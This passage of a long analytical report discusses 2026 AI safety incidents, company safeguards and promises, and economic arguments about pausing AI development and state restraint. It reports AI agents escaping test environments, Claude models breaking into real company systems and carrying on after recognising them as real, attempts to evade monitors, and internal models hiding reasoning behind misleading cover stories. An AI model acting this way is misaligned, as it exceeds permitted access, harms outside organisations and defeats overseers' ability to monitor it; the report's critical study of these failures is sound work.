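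Safety was plainly behind on timing, because OpenAI began shutting down the evaluation 54 days after agents had shown that they could get out of their environment. But OpenAI lost most of that time because it didn't use safeguards it had already developed. Contributors to the Singapore Consensus likewise think existing methods could have prevented many recent incidents. A company can start using existing safeguards faster than it can solve an open research problem.

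OpenAI has since made monitoring compulsory when its more capable models use tools in training and evaluations. For the most severe alerts, staff should pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. That is quick for people, but the agents in July posted an average of about 290 messages and files every half hour. OpenAI eventually wants software to shut down the worst cases without waiting for a person.

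### Incidents elsewhere

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that Claude had broken into real systems in six of the 141,006 evaluation runs reviewed, affecting three organisations in total. Claude was doing hacking exercises and was told that it had no internet access, but it did have access because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the security company that supplied the test environment.

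Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that had the same name as the exercise's fictional target, and reached a database containing several hundred rows of live data. It eventually recognised in all four of its runs that the system was real, but never stopped for that reason. Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software library. The package stayed there for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems. One belonged to a security company, and Claude used credentials taken from it to get further into the company's systems. Claude had reasoned that this would be "NOT okay" on the real internet, but concluded that it was in a simulation, partly because the computers gave the year as 2026. The third model, an unreleased one, scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application, but stopped once it realised that the target was real.

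Anthropic considers these incidents closer to operational failures than alignment failures. That description is reasonable for a model that believed what its developer had told it, but less so for Opus 4.7, which carried on after recognising that the system was real. The earliest incident was in April, and Anthropic took about three months to notice it. The two organisations it had reached hadn't noticed either. Anthropic temporarily halted training and strengthened its security, according to the OECD's *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026).

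Companies then began finding many more cases. *Top AI companies probing tens of thousands of security incidents* (Mills, 2026) reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and outside researchers were investigating tens of thousands of incidents by late September. The incidents included escapes from test environments, website hijackings and attempts to avoid monitors. OpenAI's agents had put 53 images from ChatGPT users online and breached an Australian government website. The same month, OpenAI paused training of its most capable models until it was confident that it had better safeguards.

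The total sounds worse than it is. It includes failed attempts and tests in which developers were trying to provoke misbehaviour, and most of the incidents are not known to have caused harm outside the companies. Claude Opus 5.5, for example, tried to escape in 1.5% of runs of one test, but Anthropic had designed the task so that escaping was the only way to complete it. Large totals are also unsurprising when companies test on this scale. If something goes wrong in 2% of 500,000 runs, there will be 10,000 incidents. Without knowing how many runs there were, or how that number has changed, we can't tell from the total whether models are getting better or worse.

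The New York Times reported that months before the attack, two OpenAI employees warned executives that the company wasn't properly monitoring its newest models during tests. Executives replied that testing had to go as fast as possible to release the models on time, according to the version in Business Standard, *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn't doing enough about security* (2026). The employees said the company added no security measures in response. They are anonymous, but the newspaper saw the messages. Outside researchers also said OpenAI initially disregarded their reports of flaws that exposed its staff's internal communications.

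OpenAI replied that it takes every safety report seriously and acts promptly on flaws that researchers find, but acknowledged that it needs to improve faster. Its reply appears in *消息称 AI 失控前 OpenAI 已接到员工警告，但高层选择无视* (杨, 2026), a Chinese summary of the newspaper's report. The summary also quotes Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI employee, who blamed the company's poor controls and careless training but thought its rivals were not much better.

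### What outside assessments can tell

People find incidents by looking for them, so a rise in disclosures may partly reflect better searching. Broad assessments avoid this problem but have others.

The most authoritative source is the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, whose expert advisers included nominees from more than 30 countries and international organisations. The report centres on an "evidence dilemma". AI capabilities change quickly, while evidence about their risks emerges slowly. If governments act early, they may lock in rules that don't work, but waiting for proof may leave people unprotected. This timing problem would exist even if every developer were careful.

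The report's findings on whether safeguards are adequate are mixed. According to a press release carried by AAP, many safeguards are improving and some failures, such as models making up facts, have become less common. But methods of managing risk remain fallible, partly because some models can recognise when they are being tested. The report's chair, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, said a gap remained between the pace of the technology and people's ability to put effective safeguards in place. According to heise, the report also found that companies' economic incentives make them less transparent.

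Seven outside reviewers scored nine companies on 37 indicators in six areas for the Future of Life Institute's July 2026 index, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026). The table gives the best grade in each area and the number of companies that failed, as listed in the institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026).

| Area | Best grade | Companies with an F |
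|---|---|---|
| Information sharing | B+ | 0 of 9 |
| Governance and accountability | B | 4 of 9 |
| Current harms | B- | 2 of 9 |
| Safety frameworks | B- | 2 of 9 |
| Risk assessment | C+ | 4 of 9 |
| Existential safety | D+ | 6 of 9 |

eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* reported that, overall, Anthropic scored highest, with a C+, and xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed.

Existential safety, which covers preparation for the most severe outcomes, is clearly the weakest area. But the institute chose the indicators and campaigns for a ban on superintelligence, so a group with other views might have graded less harshly. The reviewers also relied largely on what companies publish, and four of the nine companies did not answer the institute's survey. A secretive company would therefore get a poor grade even if its private precautions were good, while another could get a good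 grade and still leave its monitors switched off during a test.

The index is better evidence that companies are unprepared than that they are becoming less prepared. None of the eight companies in the December 2025 edition did well on existential risk either, according to The Independent's *‘Most harmful’ AI revealed in new safety study*. If models became much more capable between the two editions while preparation stayed poor, the shortfall grew, but letter grades are too coarse to measure by how much.

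### Investment and promises

Outsiders have little information about how much of their effort AI companies devote to safety. OpenAI says that it moved staff to security and alignment after the July attack and is using significantly more compute for monitoring, but it gives no totals.

In the best-known estimate, the Emerging Technology Observatory at Georgetown University found that about 2% of AI papers published between 2017 and 2022 were about safety. That figure predates most of the current boom and leaves out work that companies don't publish. A small share also doesn't necessarily mean too little safety research, since the number of safety papers was growing quickly in those years and a small field that solves the right problems might be enough. Many projects are hard to classify because the same work can serve both goals. For example, training a model to follow instructions makes it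 both safer and more useful.

In July 2023, OpenAI promised to devote 20% of the compute it had secured by then to aligning superintelligence. It dissolved the team responsible less than a year later, and Fortune reported that the team had never received anything close to that amount.

Companies have weakened other promises and cited competition as the reason. In April 2025, OpenAI revised its safety framework to say that it might relax its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It set conditions for doing so, including publicly acknowledging the change. In February 2026, Anthropic dropped a central promise from 2023 not to train more powerful models unless it could first show that its safeguards were adequate. Its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, told Time that it made little sense for the company to restrict itself alone while competitors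 raced ahead.

This reasoning may be sincere, since the world may be no safer if a careful company stops and a careless one takes its place. But a promise that depends on what rivals do gives the least protection when competition is fiercest, and each company that relaxes its standards gives the others a reason to follow. Weaker promises also force outsiders to rely more on the companies' judgement, though they don't prove that the companies' safeguards are weaker. OpenAI and Anthropic both halted training this summer without having promised to.

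### Doubts about unreleased models

On 24 November, Axios published *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026), an article based on more than two dozen sources. It reported that many employees at the two leading companies no longer believed the strongest internal models could be safely released. Sources said these models were far more powerful than the public ones and had been difficult or impossible to contain in internal tests. Some insiders thought researchers could fix this, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models.

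The most worrying claim from sources was that the most advanced internal models sometimes hid their reasoning completely, or wrote a misleading "cover story" for the people checking it. OpenAI's hopes of catching another attack early depend heavily on agents writing down what they are doing, as they did in July. If stronger models stop doing so, a safeguard that would have worked in July may fail on them, and the gap in protection will grow even if OpenAI applies the safeguard every time.

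In response, an OpenAI spokesperson said the company had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic said that "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that its responsibility begins in training. It also said that it may slow down or hold back even if doing so has drawbacks, and that it had delayed part of a recent model's training to improve security. Anthropic is right about internal models, since an unreleased model led the attack on Hugging Face. Companies that kept their best models to themselves would reduce misuse by customers but could still lose control of their own agents.

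Anonymous sources can't show how common a view is, and frightened employees may be the most likely to talk to a reporter. These sources also gave no test results that others could check. But they have seen models that outsiders haven't, and in the responses Mills reports, neither company denied that the models were hard to control.

### Evidence that safety is keeping up

There is good evidence that developers can make models behave better as the models become more capable. In Gray Swan's tests, Claude Opus 5.5 cheated less than a third as often as its predecessor, Opus 5, and OpenAI's newest models did better still. Of the three Claude models that broke into real systems, only the newest stopped when it recognised what it was doing. It had already broken into a company's application by then, and Anthropic cautions that this wasn't a controlled comparison of the models.

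However, tests may overstate good behaviour, and these results measure only the rate of misbehaviour. Expected harm also depends, among other things, on how much agents are used. That use is growing rapidly, so expected harm could rise even as the rate falls.

AI also helps with safety work. Anthropic began its review of 141,006 runs on 23 July and had identified all three incidents by the next day, which nobody could have done by reading the runs one at a time. OpenAI is using its own models to attack its test environments continuously, to find weaknesses before other agents do. If this help grows as fast as capabilities do, it could keep the gap from widening. But METR's experience is a reason not to count on it, because its investigators needed AI to get through the evidence and then had to allow for the AI's mistakes. Researchers can check whether an agent has found a real security flaw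 more easily than whether it has correctly judged another agent's motives, so AI may help least with the alignment questions that matter most.

Developers sometimes act before harm occurs. In 2025, three leading companies strengthened the safeguards on new models because, after testing, they could not rule out that the models would help people make biological weapons.

The strongest point on this side is that the damage so far has been small, and critics who say the warnings go beyond the evidence can reasonably cite it. Hugging Face lost limited private data, the organisations that Claude broke into suffered modest intrusions, and nobody is known to have died. According to Mills's September report, some people at OpenAI regard the Hugging Face attack as a one-off that better controls will make less likely to recur.

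How much comfort we can take from the record depends partly on arithmetic. If an event has not occurred in n independent trials, statisticians can be 95% confident only that its probability is below about

3/n

If there have been 30,000 incidents without a catastrophe, the chance of a catastrophe per incident could still be as high as one in 10,000. Another 300,000 incidents like these could then bring anywhere from no catastrophes to about 30. The real danger from current models is probably far below that upper limit, since most incidents are trivial. But the calculation assumes that future agents will be like past ones, and more capable agents could do more harm.

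The damage was also small because the agents were trying to pass a test, and wrecking Hugging Face wouldn't have helped them do that. OpenAI's control over them had little to do with it. They had access to dozens of Hugging Face's servers, and OpenAI didn't notice for several days, so they could have done more harm. The attack is reassuring about the agents' aims, but it gives reason to doubt that OpenAI could have stopped them.

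This evidence supports the claim about timing, since agents at both OpenAI and Anthropic could break into real systems weeks or months before the company had safeguards that would reliably detect it. It also supports the more limited claim that protection was inadequate in mid-2026, when both companies were running capable models without enough of it. Their own employees say the companies still struggle to control the strongest models. The broader claim that protection is getting steadily worse across all of AI is unproven. Released models from the leading developers seem to behave better than their predecessors, and nobody outside the companies has the figures on use, detection and damage needed to tell whether that is enough. The shortfall is most likely to be growing for unreleased models, but the evidence for that comes mainly from people who can't publish what they have seen.

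## Would slower development reduce the risk?

Slowing down reduces the risk only if people use the extra time to make later systems safer. Otherwise they live with dangerous models for longer. So the answer depends mostly on how much researchers can improve safety in a month, which nobody knows.

### Amodei's argument and the replies

Amodei thinks the campaigners who wanted a pause in 2023 had no good answer to the question "what would you do with the extra time?" The models of 2023 couldn't act coherently as agents and weren't capable of much deception, cheating or hacking. He compares looking for alignment problems in them to studying human psychology "by performing experiments on bacteria". Today's models do misbehave in these ways, so researchers can learn from them. He believes an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk, if researchers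 spent it on alignment. The public would also have more time to decide how people should use AI.

The Hugging Face attack helped convince him that the need is now urgent, because a more capable swarm of agents could have done catastrophic damage. He wants companies to take the time to align and safeguard each model, and outsiders to confirm that they have.

The attack supports his claim that today's models are worth studying, since METR used the agents' messages to learn a great deal about how they cooperate and deceive. But it also shows that time isn't enough, because OpenAI had weeks of warning and didn't use safeguards it already had.

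Some people think a year or two is far too little. Soares and his colleague Eliezer Yudkowsky want a worldwide ban on advanced AI, under a treaty with no end date. Bostrom (2026) writes in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* that they seem to want superintelligence eventually, and that they suggest genetically engineered geniuses could help humanity build it safely. In the interview *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong*, Ord also argues that a ban on superintelligence is possible. Geoffrey Irving, formerly chief scientist at Britain's AI Security Institute, told Reed in June that the companies' plans for controlling superintelligence could work, but that nobody has a strong argument that they will. He expects superintelligence in two to three years.

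Amodei's dismissal of the 2023 pause is also open to question, because an early slowdown can teach governments how to run a later one, even if researchers learn little from the models. But Bostrom warns that people who sit through a pause and see no benefit may refuse the next one, when it matters more.

### Two kinds of hazard

To compare these views, it helps to separate the dangers that depend on time from those that don't. The hazard rate is the chance per month that a catastrophe happens, given that it has not happened yet. Monthly hazards add up to a cumulative hazard, H, and the probability of a catastrophe is

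P = 1 − e^(−H)

A hazard of 0.01 a month for a year gives a cumulative hazard, H, of 0.12 and a probability of about 11%. A probability of 75% corresponds to H = 1.386.

Bostrom's *Superintelligence* distinguished state hazard from step hazard. State hazard comes from being in a dangerous situation, so it builds up with time. *State vs. step risk* gives the example of an asteroid, which is more likely to hit Earth by 2030 than by 2029. With AI, state hazard builds up each month that a model is in use, because the model has more chances to do harm. Step hazard comes from moving to a new situation. Each gain in AI capability creates step hazard, because nobody yet knows how the stronger model will behave.

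Slower development can raise or lower the risk, depending on how much a company learns in the extra time. For example, say a company's current model has a state hazard of 0.01 a month and the step to its next model has a hazard of 0.1. If the company takes ten months over the step, the total hazard H is 0.2 and the chance of catastrophe is 18%. If it takes 20 months and learns nothing, H rises to 0.3 and the chance to 26%. But if it learns enough in those 20 months to halve both hazards on average, H falls to 0.15 and the chance to 14%.

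### Gan's model of an AI company

The economist Li Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, builds both hazards into a model of a company that divides its compute among customers, capability research and safety research. Capability research produces stronger models, which then speed up the research. Safety research adds to a stock of knowledge, S, that protects against the current model and every later one:

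hazard rate = (state hazard + step hazard × speed of progress) × e^(−S)

Each time S grows by 0.69, the hazard halves.

Gan takes the main numbers from the AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, published in August. They cover the period from the automated coder, the group's milestone for fully automated software engineering, to AI that dominates top human experts at virtually every mental task. At full speed, this period lasts 18 months and carries a 75% chance of irreversible AI takeover. Gan assumes that the company's compute doubles every six months, and that the company normally uses half of it for capability research, 5% for safety research and the rest for customers. Progress is slow at first and then very fast, so about three-quarters of the risk falls in the last three months.

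If safety research discovered nothing, a regulator that held capability research to 7.7% of compute would lengthen the 18 months to 30 and raise the chance of catastrophe by 5.4 percentage points. The company would still take every dangerous step, and people would be exposed to each model for longer.

Safety research changes this result if it is productive enough. For a company that pauses and then carries on exactly as before, the net hazard saved by a short pause is, per month,

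(knowledge gained in a month × hazard still ahead) − current state hazard

At the start of the 18 months, a month of research at the usual 5% of compute adds 0.086 to S, the hazard ahead is 1.386, and the hazard from the current state is 0.002. Pausing for a month therefore reduces the total hazard by about 0.117 (0.086 × 1.386 − 0.002). After month 15.9, a pause increases the total hazard, because the current model is already very dangerous and little hazard remains ahead for new knowledge to reduce.

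A company could also do more safety research without slowing development, by using compute that would otherwise serve customers. This doesn't extend the time spent at any level of capability, so it can't increase the risk in the same way. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) concludes that even a small chance of catastrophe justifies substantial investment in safety.

### How 75% could become 8%

Gan then imagines a regulator who promises that the hazard rate will never exceed a fixed ceiling and that no level of capability will arrive more than 12 months late. The regulator chooses the 12-month limit because a rival would need about a year to catch up.

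The ceiling is 0.0492 a month for all companies together, or about 0.016 each if there are three. Without any safety knowledge, the final model's state hazard would be 2.82 a month, about 57 times the combined ceiling. Getting it down to that ceiling takes about 5.8 halvings.

At the usual share of compute, a month of safety research removes 8.3% of all later hazard. Giving safety research all the compute, 20 times as much, makes it only 2.74 times as fast, because Gan assumes diminishing returns. One halving then takes 2.94 months, and the total is

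5.84 halvings × 2.94 months ≈ 17.2 months

The regulator has the original 18 months plus 12 months of permitted delay, or 30 months in total. Safety research must be at least 57% (17.2/30) as productive as Gan assumes to finish the halvings in that time. If it were only half as productive as Gan assumes, the halvings would take more than 34 months, and no plan could keep both promises.

That minimum is too generous, because a company that spends everything on safety research can't develop anything. Gan therefore works out a practical plan in which the company spends a year entirely on safety research, then follows its original path a year late. By then its compute has quadrupled, so capability research needs only an eighth of it instead of half, and safety research gets the rest. The plan works if safety research is at least 0.69 times as productive as assumed. At that level, the chance of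 catastrophe is 8%, and customers lose 13% of the value they would have received from AI over five years.

| Lowest productivity the regulator must allow for (assumed value = 1) | Best plan Gan finds | Chance of catastrophe | Five-year service value lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any, with no regulation | Full speed | 75% at the assumed productivity | None |
| Below 0.57 | No plan can keep both promises | – | – |
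| 0.57 to 0.69 | None found, but one may exist | – | – |
| 0.69 | 12 months of safety research, then the original path | 8% | 13% |
| 1 | 7.5 months of safety research, then the original path with some services | 8% at the assumed productivity | 4.1% |

The plan would be harder to carry out than the 13% loss suggests. Customers would get nothing for 30 months, and the loss looks small only because most of the five-year value comes later, when the company has far more compute. Gan assumes that compute keeps growing whatever the regulator does, but a company with no customers for two and a half years would struggle to pay for that growth. The plan in the last row loses less value and is more realistic, but the regulator would need better evidence that safety research works.

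### Where the numbers come from

The inputs to this example are judgments. The AI Futures Project offered its figures "for the sake of example" and said it was highly uncertain about how fast AI would progress and how hard alignment would be. It guessed that strict limits on risk could lower the chance of takeover from 75% to around 40% while keeping the United States ahead of China. Gan treats those limits as a year's pause and calculates how productive safety research would have to be to produce that improvement, which gives the 8.3% a month.

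Nobody has measured the productivity of safety research in this way. Researchers can count how often a model cheats before and after they apply a new training method, but they can't yet say how much the method lowers the chance of losing control of a much stronger model. Gan concludes that this measurement is what a regulator most needs.

Some other inputs have little effect on the required productivity. It would be the same if the full-speed risk were 25%, 10% or 5% instead of 75%, because Gan lowers the ceiling in proportion. A slower 36-month period would reduce it slightly, but the year-long plan would then forgo 43% of five-year services instead of 13%.

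A more important assumption is that lessons from today's models still apply to much stronger ones. If half of the safety knowledge became useless as models grew stronger, the year-long plan would work only if safety research were more productive than Gan assumes. Amodei's argument has the same weakness, because even if researchers learn a great deal about today's models, a superintelligence may fail in ways that none of them showed.

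A monthly ceiling on the hazard also doesn't guarantee a low total risk by itself. A constant hazard of 0.0492 a month adds up to a 77% chance of catastrophe over 30 months. Gan's plan carries much less risk because the hazard stays far below the ceiling for most of that time.

### The people who would die waiting

Slower development would delay AI's benefits, even if it made AI safer. Amodei believes that AI could cure most major diseases within 5 to 10 years, and his father died of a disease that doctors learned to cure a few years later.

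Bostrom makes the most systematic version of this argument. He rejects the comparison between building superintelligence and playing Russian roulette. A better comparison, he thinks, is risky surgery for a disease that will otherwise be fatal, because about 170,000 people already die every day. Suppose people have an average of 40 years left without superintelligence and 1,400 years with it, because it cures ageing. If launching it kills everyone with probability x, launching still raises life expectancy as long as

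(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

which is true for any x below about 97%.

This compares launching now with never launching. When Bostrom allows for waiting, the answer changes. If safety work steadily reduces an initial risk p₀ at rate r, the best time to wait in his basic model is

t = (1/r) × ln[p₀(m₀ + r) / (m₀ − m₁)]

Here m₀ is the yearly death rate without superintelligence, 1/40, and m₁ is the rate with it, 1/1,400. If safety work reduces the risk by 10% a year, the best wait is about eight months when the initial risk is 20% and about nine years when it is 50%. Bostrom finds that the best delay is usually modest, and that very slow safety progress is a reason to launch sooner, because waiting then reduces the risk so little.

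His formula favours waiting on the assumptions of people who are worried about AI. With an initial risk of 75% and Gan's rate of safety progress, the best wait is about 3.4 years, by which time the risk would be about 2%. Amodei hopes for a shorter wait of a year or two.

The formula also overstates the harm of a short delay. It uses a death rate of 2.5% a year, but 170,000 deaths a day is about 0.8% of the world's population a year. With a death rate near the real one, the eight-month wait in the first example becomes roughly ten years.

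The ethics are more contentious than the arithmetic. Bostrom counts only the interests of people alive now, and he says the risk in his model can also represent the share of people who die. The same reasoning would therefore justify killing 95% of people so that the other 5% could live for 1,400 years, since the average would rise from 40 years to 70. Most people would find that monstrous. Counting future generations would favour much longer delays, as Bostrom argued in 2003. He leaves that perspective out of the new paper and says his models don't support any particular policy.

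The harm from delay also depends on what slows down. A company that stopped training stronger models could still let scientists use its existing ones, so medical research would continue with AI's help. Gan's year-long plan, which cuts off customers completely, would be much worse for patients than a pause that gave customers all the compute. But that pause would produce less safety research than Gan's plan.

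### Does faster growth make the world safer?

The economist Philip Trammell and the AI investor Leopold Aschenbrenner argue in *Existential Risk and Growth* (2025) that technological stagnation isn't safe either. Nuclear weapons and engineered viruses would still exist. If the risk of catastrophe from existing technology stayed at 0.1% a year, the cumulative risk would reach 63% after 1,000 years and keep rising towards certainty.

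If the hazard depends only on the level of technology, the total hazard is the sum over all levels of

hazard at that level × time spent there

Moving through a dangerous period twice as fast therefore halves the total risk from it. Growth also makes people richer, and so willing to give up more consumption for safety. Annual risk may therefore rise at first and fall later, as pollution has in some countries. The authors conclude that the growth rate that minimises risk is usually above zero and may easily be high.

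In *Strategy* (2026), from the business newsletter 2PM, Web Smith takes this result as a case against slowing down and writes that risk "is outrun". That goes too far, because growth can be above zero without being as fast as possible, and a delay of a year or two isn't permanent stagnation. The result is also about speeding up all technology together. In their 2024 version, Trammell and Aschenbrenner accept that promoting vaccines while discouraging the engineering of viruses may reduce the risk from pandemics more than speeding up or slowing down everything. Promoting safety research while discouraging capability research could likewise reduce the risk from AI more than changing the pace of both.

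They also give an example in which acceleration is disastrous. Suppose technology, A, makes the world more dangerous while safety measures improve on a timetable of their own:

hazard = A / (1 + t)²

If A grows like the square root of 1 + t, the hazards add up to a finite total and humanity has a chance of surviving forever, but if A grows like (1 + t)^1.5, the total is infinite and a catastrophe is certain. The second case is close to what people fear from AI, where more compute can speed up capabilities more than it speeds up safety research.

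The argument for speed is weakest for step hazard, the danger that comes from taking each new step in development. An example in slides that Trammell and Aschenbrenner presented in January 2025 is building an AI with unknown but immediate effects. If each step is equally dangerous however quickly people take it, speed makes no direct difference. If running several risky experiments at once is more dangerous than running them one after another, going faster directly adds to the danger. Better safety policy in a richer world could still offset this.

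Other existential risks probably don't justify hurrying AI development either. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (2022) estimates that delaying superintelligence by a year would lower the risk from AI by about 1% and raise the risk from natural disasters by only 0.0001%. Including nuclear war and climate change doesn't alter the conclusion, though engineered pandemics would add more to the risk of waiting. The 1% is a rough guess, but even a reduction a hundred times smaller would far exceed the added risk from natural disasters.

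### Rivals and unused compute

A country can slow down alone only until its rivals catch up. The AI Futures Project thinks the United States leads China by four to eight months. It expects that China would need about a year to catch up if American companies stopped, because Chinese companies learn so much from American models. In Gan's example, a lead of only six months would shrink the window from 30 months to 24, and safety research would have to be at least 0.72 times as productive as assumed.

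This limits how long a country can wait, but it doesn't make racing safe. American companies can't yet protect their models from foreign governments, so China might steal a superhuman model soon after they built one. The group suggests slowing down while improving security could leave the United States with a larger lead. An agreement with China could provide years of extra time, and perhaps decades.

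A long pause also risks a sudden jump in AI capabilities when it ends, because chips and algorithms may keep improving while nobody uses them to train stronger models. Researchers call this buildup an "overhang", and the AI Futures Project compares the unused compute to "dry tinder". If compute doubled every six months, a company would come out of a two-year pause with 16 times as much as it had at the start. On Gan's assumptions, its capability research would immediately become four times as fast.

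Surprisingly, Gan finds that a 12-month pause at the very start, followed by a return to full effort, lowers the chance of catastrophe by 4.7 percentage points even if safety research discovers nothing. This is because the company waits while its model is fairly harmless, then spends less time at the dangerous levels. But the result assumes that each step is no more dangerous when the company takes it quickly, which people who worry about an overhang deny. Sudden progress would also leave people less time to notice mistakes. The company can avoid a sudden jump by returning to its old pace, as in Gan's year-long plan, but somebody would have to make sure that it did.

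Bostrom lists other ways a pause could go wrong. Work might move to less careful countries or, if governments exempted national security, to the armed forces. A temporary pause might become permanent, and enforcing it might require a dangerous amount of state power. A badly designed pause could delay medical progress by years without making the world safer.

### When to slow down

Many of these arguments are about when to slow down. Bostrom favours moving quickly until very capable AI exists and then pausing before people deploy it widely, which he calls "swift to harbor, slow to berth". During the pause, researchers could study the actual system and use it to help with their research. He expects a few weeks or months of very rapid safety progress, then about a year of fairly rapid progress, and much less after that. The AI Futures Project also thinks extra time is most valuable late in development,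 when the danger is greatest and AI systems can do more of the safety research.

Gan's results suggest that pausing too late is riskier than pausing too early. In the basic scenario, the best time for a 12-month pause that moves capability researchers' compute into safety work is at the start, when it lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 15%. Waiting is clearly better only if safety research becomes more productive as models improve and early lessons also lose their value. If safety research became three times as productive and half of the early knowledge was lost, the best time to start would be just after month 9. The chance of catastrophe would then be 27%, compared with 30% for a pause at the start. Pausing in the final weeks could be worse than not pausing at all.

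"Early" here means soon after AI can fully automate software engineering. The AI Futures Project is confident that aggressive pacing would be good from about that point, but in August its members disagreed about whether it was already worthwhile. Some thought it clearly was, and others expected little or no benefit. They all wanted companies and the government to begin with a moderate version, partly because a plan to wait might never be carried out. AI might also pass more dangerous milestones before everyone agreed that it had reached this one.

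## Have warnings of catastrophe led states to hold back AI research?

No government has publicly stopped or capped civilian AI research because it feared a catastrophe. Since 2023, governments have signed declarations about the danger, funded institutes to study it and restricted some releases and exports, while spending far more to make AI more capable. A state could have abandoned a secret military project, so this answer covers only what states do openly.

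A limit on AI research would govern what a company may train or test in its own data centres, but most existing rules apply later, when a company releases a model, sells it abroad or puts it to a particular use. The European Union's AI Act exempts research and testing before a model goes on the market, and China's 2023 rules on generative AI exempt organisations that don't offer it to the public. Rules that apply only from release can reduce misuse, but they don't cover unreleased models such as the one that led the attack on Hugging Face.

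### From Bletchley to New Delhi

Rishi Sunak, then Britain's prime minister, hosted the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023. Twenty-eight countries, including the United States and China, signed a declaration with the EU that the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm". They agreed to study the risks together and to meet again. None agreed to limit the training of AI models, and Sunak had said a week before the summit that Britain would not "rush to regulate".

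The Seoul summit in May 2024 came closer to limiting research itself. Sixteen companies promised not to develop or deploy a model if they couldn't keep its risks below certain thresholds. But the promise was voluntary, and each company would choose its own thresholds. Twenty-seven countries and the EU, but not China, promised only to work on shared thresholds for severe risks in time for the next summit, in Paris. The Paris summit's statement didn't include any shared thresholds.

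By February 2025 the mood had changed. In Paris that month, US Vice President JD Vance said he had come to talk about "AI opportunity", not AI safety. France announced €109 billion of mostly private investment in AI, and the EU said it would mobilise €200 billion. About 60 countries signed a statement on inclusive and sustainable AI, but the United States and Britain refused. Britain complained that the text did too little about national security and global governance, whereas Vance warned against too much regulation. Within months both countries had removed the word "safety" from the names of their AI safety institutes.

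India called its summit in February 2026 the AI Impact Summit and concentrated on spreading the benefits of AI to poorer countries. More than 80 countries endorsed a voluntary declaration, this time including the United States, Britain and China. But Michael Kratsios, the head of the American delegation, told the summit that his government totally rejected global governance of AI.

The emphasis moved from safety to opportunity over these four meetings. But the shift probably reduced restraint less than it seems to have, because governments hadn't agreed to restrain research even at Bletchley, when they were most worried.

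The summer's incidents brought the risks of AI back to the United Nations. On 23 September 2026, the chief executives of OpenAI, Anthropic and Hugging Face briefed the Security Council on them, according to ABC News. The Council can impose obligations on every country, but the United States and China can each veto them. The day after the briefing, Trump wrote that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is", in a post reproduced in Political Wire's *Trump Says No Moves Toward U.S.-China AI Guardrails* (2026).

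### The United States

President Joe Biden's executive order of October 2023 was the furthest the US government has gone towards supervising AI research for safety. Companies had to tell the government when they trained a model using more than 10^26 computing operations and share the results of their safety tests, but the order did not limit what they could train. Donald Trump revoked it on his first day back in office in January 2025, and that July he published an AI strategy titled "Winning the Race".

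He has kept to that view through the warnings of 2026. In July he said of the AI race, "Whoever wins that race is probably going to win", according to Asia Times (2026). In September, when Amodei, Altman, Musk and Hassabis all backed a slowdown, he told reporters in Ireland, "Whoever wins with AI wins". On the White House website, the menu above *President Trump Talks China, Iran, Super Intelligence, and the Path Ahead* (2026) lists "Lead the World in SI" first among the administration's top priorities, ahead of the economy and national security.

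The administration doesn't deny that AI is dangerous. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who leads the American side in talks with China, has called Chinese models used in cyberattacks "dangerous", according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). He concluded that American companies must stay ahead, because their lead is the best defence. By this reasoning, evidence that AI is getting more dangerous is a reason to develop it faster. That may make sense for hacking, where a better model can find a country's weaknesses before its enemies do, but it makes much less sense for loss of control, because an American company could lose control of its own system however far behind China was.

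The US government has been willing to hold back AI research in China. Since October 2022 it has banned exports of the most advanced AI chips to China, and on 16 November 2026 the Commerce Department tightened the rules again. The new restrictions also cover chips in other countries' data centres, where Chinese companies can rent computing power. Bessent said the best chip China could buy under licence was Nvidia's H200, a chip in the company's second tier.

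These controls are probably the largest deliberate restraint that any government has placed on AI research. But American officials have justified them mainly by China's military ambitions and the need to keep a lead, and the controls do not restrict American research. They have also worked imperfectly. Asia Times describes Chinese companies smuggling in chips, renting data centres in Southeast Asia, and making models more efficient. Some allegedly train their models on the outputs of American models, a technique called distillation, which needs far less compute than training a model from scratch.

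### China

Xi Jinping sounds more cautious than Trump. At the White House on 24 September he said that the two countries had the ability and the responsibility to keep AI "always under human control". The Business Times' *'Under human control'* (2026) took this as a sign of some openness to limits, and noted that the two leaders had never before jointly addressed warnings that AI could threaten humanity.

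However, Xi did not propose a limit on training. A government can insist on human control and still develop AI as fast as it can, since nearly every developer also says people should stay in control. Trump added in his post that leaving AI where it is "is China's position also". He may have been exaggerating, but nothing in Xi's remarks contradicted him.

Chinese policy is mostly about building and using AI. In January 2025 the state set up a national AI investment fund of about 60 billion yuan ($8 billion), and that August it published its "AI Plus" plan to spread the technology through industry, science and public services. At a conference in Shanghai on 17 July 2026, China formed AI partnerships with 28 countries, most of them in the Global South. Zhu Min, a former deputy governor of China's central bank, told a World Economic Forum panel in June that the country's priority was to use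 AI in its factories, and that its advantage had never been in building the largest model.

If Zhu is right, China might lose less than the United States from a limit on the largest training runs. But many people in China suspect that such limits are meant to keep the country behind. Chen Xia, a columnist quoted by Asia Times, thinks Washington wants global rules that would put other countries at a permanent disadvantage. The Chinese government prefers to negotiate through the UN, which it calls the main channel for governing AI (Global Times, *China always participates in global AI governance with constructive, responsible attitude*, 2026). Trump hasn't offered a verified limit on American research in exchange for a Chinese one, so nobody knows whether Xi would accept.

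### What Trump and Xi agreed

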